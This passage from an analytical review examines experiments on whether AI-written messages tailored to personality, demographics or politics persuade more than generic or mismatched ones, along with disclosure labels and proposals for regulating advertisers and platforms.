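People tend to overstate what they would pay when the money isn't real, as it wasn't in these studies. Matz and colleagues argue, citing research, that stated willingness to pay still reflects actual demand. Overstatement also matters less here than it would in setting a price, because it should inflate the answers after both ads and mostly cancel out when the two are compared.

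The near-zero effects on willingness to pay in the preregistered Study 3c are stronger evidence against the paper's claims, but that study was too small to be conclusive. Its confidence intervals suggest that it had an 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of about 0.33, and the effects on willingness to pay elsewhere in the paper were all smaller than that.

The positive results on spending, including the one for the Rome trip, come from study designs that leave more room for other explanations. People probably found matched messages somewhat more appealing. It is unclear from this evidence whether the messages changed anyone's opinions or spending, and any effect on these is probably smaller than the effect on ratings.

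### Does it help to tell people?

Labeling personalized messages is an obvious remedy if they do persuade, but Matz and colleagues see initial evidence in Study 1b that it may not work. They told 141 people that GPT-3 had written the ads, told another 176 that it had also tailored them to different personalities, and told a further 154 nothing. The matching effects did not differ significantly between the groups.

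The evidence on whether disclosure weakens the effect of matching is very thin. Among people who received no disclosure, the coefficient for conscientiousness was 0.31. It was lower by 0.15 with the first disclosure and by 0.17 with the second, so the estimated effect roughly halved. These reductions were not significant because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for the first runs from a reduction of 0.38, which would wipe out the effect, to an increase of 0.09. For extraversion, the estimated reductions were only 0.08 and 0.05, but the intervals again include a near-total loss of the effect. Comparing effects between subgroups requires many more people than testing the effect itself. The study would have needed roughly 1,800 participants instead of 471 to have a good chance of detecting that disclosure had halved the extraversion effect.

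The response scale is another problem, because participants chose between two ads and any disclosure applied to both. If learning about the AI had made both ads much less convincing, their preference could have stayed the same. The study therefore can't show whether a label reduces the total influence of an AI-written ad, which is what a regulator would want to know.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They used real political ads from Facebook, not AI-written ones, and had a language model score each ad's text for its appeal to people high or low in openness. Participants came from the top and bottom 30% on that trait. Each person rated five ads that didn't suit them and ten that did, five of which came with a popup warning that the ad seemed tailored to appeal to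 them. The popup covered the ad until the participant closed it.

| Study | Participants | Drop in rating without targeting | Drop in rating with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 (not significant) |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 (not significant) |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 (p = 0.046) |

Both drops are in points on a five-point scale, relative to targeted ads without a warning. The warnings did not remove the advantage of targeting. Carrella and colleagues also conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect, because all three estimates fall within a band of ±0.126 that they treat as practically equivalent to zero. That band is too wide, because the whole advantage of targeting was only 0.149 to 0.215, so a warning could remove more than half of it and still count as having no effect. A rough pooling of the three studies gives a drop of about 0.04, or around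 a quarter of the advantage, so the warnings help a little.

The wording of the warning may matter too. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people took the popup as confirmation that the ad was right for them. Participants also knew that the targeting relied on their own answers to an earlier survey, which is less intrusive than a profile inferred from their browsing. Simchon and colleagues cite earlier research in which ads lost much of their effect once people learned that the advertiser had used outside or inferred data without their consent. A label that explains where the profile came from might work better than one that says the ad is personalized. These studies measured ratings, so they could have missed a drop in clicks or sharing caused by the warning.

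### Regulating advertisers and platforms

Matz and colleagues want regulators to focus on advertisers and platforms instead of individual messages. They have doubts about labels, and they also argue that an auditor can hardly reconstruct what any one viewer saw when every person receives a different ad, and that AI can produce such ads faster than anyone can check them. They propose holding the account behind the messages, or the platform that hosts them, to an overall standard of truthfulness. Without such oversight, they expect an arms race, like the one over computer viruses, between software that looks for overly intrusive messages and platforms or bad actors who try to evade it. They also call for research on how rules for the language models themselves could prevent uses such as encouraging compulsive buying.

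The argument about auditing is the strongest part of this case, and it would hold even if labels worked perfectly. But it applies mainly to outsiders. A platform can store every version of an ad and the audience that received it, so requiring platforms to keep those records and open them to auditors would address much of the problem.

A truthfulness standard seems less suited to the kind of influence the paper studied. The Rome ad for disorganized people told them they could sleep in, and the loyalty speech told readers that climate change threatens places they love. Both could pass a fact-check. If the worry is that a campaign can tell each voter a different true thing, regulators would need rules about using psychological profiles, or about how finely a campaign may divide its audience.

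## Have later experiments found that AI tailoring persuades more?

Rules about psychological profiles matter most if profiles make AI-written messages more persuasive. Three months after Matz et al. (2024) came out, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, reported an experiment in which profiles didn't help. They recruited 8,587 Americans through Prolific and asked each for seven demographic facts, such as age, religion and occupation, and three political ones (party, ideology and engagement).

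GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words, each defending a position on one of four issues. A random 64% of participants read an argument tailored to between one and nine facts about them. Another 16% read a generic argument, 10% read one tailored to facts that weren't true of them, and 10% read nothing. Everyone answered five questions about the issue. Unlike Study 4 of the 2024 paper, this experiment included a mismatched message and measured people's actual views.

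| Gain in support over reading nothing (points) | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The generic arguments were 1.4 points more persuasive on average than the tailored ones, which could be chance (p = 0.226). The 95% interval for the advantage of tailoring, calculated from that p-value, is about −3.6 to +0.9 points, so a gain of much more than a point looks unlikely for these issues and this prompt. On China and NATO, the tailored arguments did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 more facts made no significant difference either (0.13 points per extra fact).

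In the last column, tailored arguments beat falsely tailored ones by a non-significant 1.7 points on average and by a significant 4.7 points on NATO. So there may well have been a matching effect of the kind the 2024 studies looked for, even though tailored messages were no more persuasive than a generic one in this experiment.

### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded in a letter to *PNAS*. According to Hackenburg and Margetts's *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), the letter offered two explanations for the null result: GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages, and the researchers had used "simple sociodemographics" where "rich psychological characteristics" would have worked better.

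Both sides accept the first explanation. People who read a tailored argument were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of a generic one to think it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. This might be because Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide the tailoring. But Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT much the same instruction in Study 4, and their tailored Rome ads still did better than the generic ones.

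They disagree about the second objection. Hackenburg and Margetts find it "puzzling", because party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and because campaigns hold such data but rarely know anyone's personality. That is a good answer about what campaigns can do now, though a weaker one about what AI could do with better data. But Teeny and Matz's objection fits poorly with their own 2024 paper, which found matching effects for political ideology, one of the ten facts GPT-4 could use.

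Hackenburg and Margetts add that, unlike several of the studies cited against them, they measured attitude change in a large randomized sample. This criticism applies to Matz et al. (2024), which mostly measured what people thought of the messages.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange makes it seem. Hackenburg and Margetts deny having concluded that personalization doesn't work; they conclude only that tailoring with current models is not guaranteed to help. In their original paper, they had suggested that the result might be a lower bound on what language models can do. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Margetts directed the finding at the "grand claims" of big tech firms' leaders, whereas the two psychologists on the other side of the exchange report a modest effect.

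### Matched against mismatched messages

Simchon and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political ads for people high or low in openness. About 800 people rated each model's ads. For ChatGPT's ads, the rating fell by 0.03 on a five-point scale for each standard deviation between the reader's openness and the ad's. For GPT-3's ads, it fell by 0.01, which was not quite statistically significant. Two other samples rated real Facebook ads, and the drops were 0.07 and 0.08, so the effect of matching was less than half as large for the AI versions as for the originals.

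They estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. The simulation counts people as persuaded when their rating crosses the middle of the scale, which is a much smaller change than switching their vote. The experiments also didn't compare tailored ads with a generic AI-written ad, so they can't show whether a campaign would gain anything by tailoring.

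The study closest to a replication of the 2024 studies comes from China. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) used the trait adjectives and 11-point comparison scale from Matz and colleagues and had GPT-4 write messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination. Among 189 participants, matching worked for only one of four combinations of trait and topic, conscientiousness with the vaccine. The researchers noticed that the messages differed in substance as well as style. The smartwatch ad for traditional people listed health data, calls and payments, while the one for open and artistic people advertised "a timepiece of art" with little about what the watch did.

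In their second study, they told GPT-4 which features every version had to mention. Matching effects then appeared in nearly all the tests, with differences of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations between people high and low on the trait. A third study used the same method for five new topics, and 16 of 18 tests were significant. Matching on agreeableness, which never worked in the 2024 studies, had an effect on at least one measure when the message asked for disaster relief donations. That fits Matz and colleagues' suggestion that their own ads had missed the altruism agreeable people care about.

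Keeping the content fixed is sensible, but there is only indirect evidence that it caused the improvement. Xu and colleagues compared separate samples rather than randomly assigning people to messages with or without fixed content. Their participants were also young and almost all university-educated.

A message's general appeal could also outweigh the effect of matching, as may have happened with the purity speech in the 2024 studies. Participants preferred the extraverted ad for a music festival by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, while no matching effect in the third study exceeded 0.68. Half of that largest effect is 0.34, which is smaller than the overall preference, so even the less extraverted half of the sample must have leaned towards the extraverted ad.

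Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2024 studies, either with a current model or with real purchases.

### Tailored against generic messages

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, for *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to their demographic and political characteristics, and others had a six-turn conversation with the model. The effects were mostly about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one.

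Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences above roughly 1.5 points. That is a large share of a total effect of 2.5 to 4 points, so they could have missed a gain that a campaign would care about. They also had a model summarize the core argument of each message, and found that the arguments in the tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. They present this as a strength because it isolates customization from the quality of the argument. It also means that GPT-4 mostly changed the presentation, although part of the promise of tailoring is to find a different argument for each person.

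The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults took part, most of them discussing a political issue with one of 19 models. The researchers personalized in three ways:

- They gave the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it.
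- They trained models on conversations that came with such data, plus nine demographic and political facts.
- They used a second model, which also saw the personal data, to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Together, the personalization methods raised persuasion only slightly, by 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point in any experiment. A model told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points, and two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A prompt to use moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values and so resembles the 2024 climate speeches, did worse than the basic prompt.

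The 0.43 figure may understate how much knowing about a person helps to persuade them, because even a model without a profile can respond to what the person writes in a conversation. The experiment measured what extra data add to that, which is a harder test than comparing two fixed ads.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, also tested persuasion in conversation and found a much larger effect. Their 900 participants debated a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, and in half the conditions the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% relative to a human opponent without it. GPT-4 without the information raised them by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant.

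The 81.2% combines the effect of arguing with GPT-4 and the effect of personalization. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so personalization alone raised the odds by roughly 49%. The p-value for this comparison was 0.04, which implies a confidence interval from about 2% to well over 100%. Each of the two conditions had only 150 debates, and small experiments that just reach significance tend to overestimate effects. Salvi and colleagues found very similar word use in GPT-4's debates with and without personal data. Word counts can miss a well-chosen argument, but this similarity makes a large effect harder to believe.

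In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested tailoring with real money. They showed 658 people, and then another 642, six short posts for cancer charities, and let them keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Each tailored post addressed one of 24 profiles combining age, gender, politics and religiosity.

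In the first study, tailored posts did not bring in significantly more donations than generic ones. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. These figures combine AI and human writers. The second study reused the AI posts from the first but had new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, so the human posts may explain some of the gain. In the second study, GPT-4.5's tailored posts were rated 4.93 out of 7, about the same as its generic posts (4.94), while its posts tailored to the wrong person were rated 4.55.

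### A test on Facebook's own system

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested AI-written ads on Meta's platforms. The ads promoted a travel article to women, men, young adults and older adults in Britain. Some versions adapted their tone to the audience, some added themes and others emphasized different parts of the article. Overall, none significantly increased engagement such as likes and shares, and adapting the tone reduced it among older adults.

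Across the four audiences combined, about 22% of the people reached engaged with a personalized ad, 21% with the generic ad, and 21% with a picture that had no text. If the words made so little difference, this test was unlikely to find that some words work better than others. Divergent delivery is also a problem here, as El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge.

Their other experiment studied this problem directly. They removed all targeting and let Meta decide who saw each ad. With the picture alone, 63% of the people reached were men. Adding text in a tone meant for women cut this to 54%. Text that emphasized what might interest young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%. Tailoring did not work for older adults, whose share fell from 14% to 8% with two of the three kinds of tailored text.

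AI tailoring can therefore change an ad's audience even when it doesn't make the ad more persuasive.

### Target, comparison and outcome

There is no good pooled estimate of the effect of AI tailoring on persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed only one study that explicitly used personalization, and in November 2026 *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still described the findings as mixed.

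Teeny and Matz's review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, proposes sorting studies by where the personal data come from, what kind of information they contain, how complex the personalization is and how the message reaches people. Kellogg Insight, reporting on the review, describes the common theme of the research as individualized messages working better than generic ones. That overstates the case for tailoring, given the experiments above. The four categories also leave out what the tailored message is compared with and how researchers measure persuasion.

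| Experiment | Tailored to | Compared with | Outcome | Effect of tailoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matz and colleagues, Study 4 | Personality | Generic | Ratings, stated spending | Gain for Rome, none significant for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Degrees of mismatch | Ratings | Very small gain |
| Xu and colleagues | Personality | Mismatched | Ratings | Gain once content was fixed |
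| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics, politics | Generic and mismatched | Attitudes | No significant gain over either |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, politics | Generic | Attitudes | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, demographics, politics | Unpersonalized conversation | Attitudes | 0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics, politics | Unpersonalized debate | Attitudes | About 49% higher odds |
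| Caffier and colleagues | Demographics, politics, religiosity | Generic and mismatched | Donations, ratings | Over generic: none, then a small gain in donations |
| El Fraihi and colleagues | Age or gender | Generic | Engagement | No significant gain |

These results don't fit well with Teeny and Matz's preferred explanation, that the effect depends on which characteristics a message is tailored to. Salvi and colleagues found the largest gain using basic demographics. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, which are surely richer than demographics, and gained less than half a point. Still, none of these experiments did all three of the following: tailor a message to personality, compare it with a generic one and measure a change in attitudes. The claim that tailoring to psychological traits would change attitudes more therefore remains untested.

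The choice of comparison message explains more of the variation in results. Matched messages usually beat mismatched ones, but their lead over generic messages is small or absent. Both patterns could occur if mismatching reduces persuasion more than matching increases it, as the ratings of GPT-4.5's charity posts suggest. The main exceptions are Salvi's debates and the Rome ads, but the debate estimate is very imprecise, and the Rome prompts may simply have produced livelier copy.

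Persuasiveness ratings have weaknesses, but differences in how studies measured persuasion explain less of the variation in their results than one might expect, because ratings do not automatically favor tailoring. People gave similar ratings to GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts. When El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people about their ads, men, women and young adults all picked the generic version most often. Where ratings did favor the tailored message, the comparison message had usually been written for someone else.
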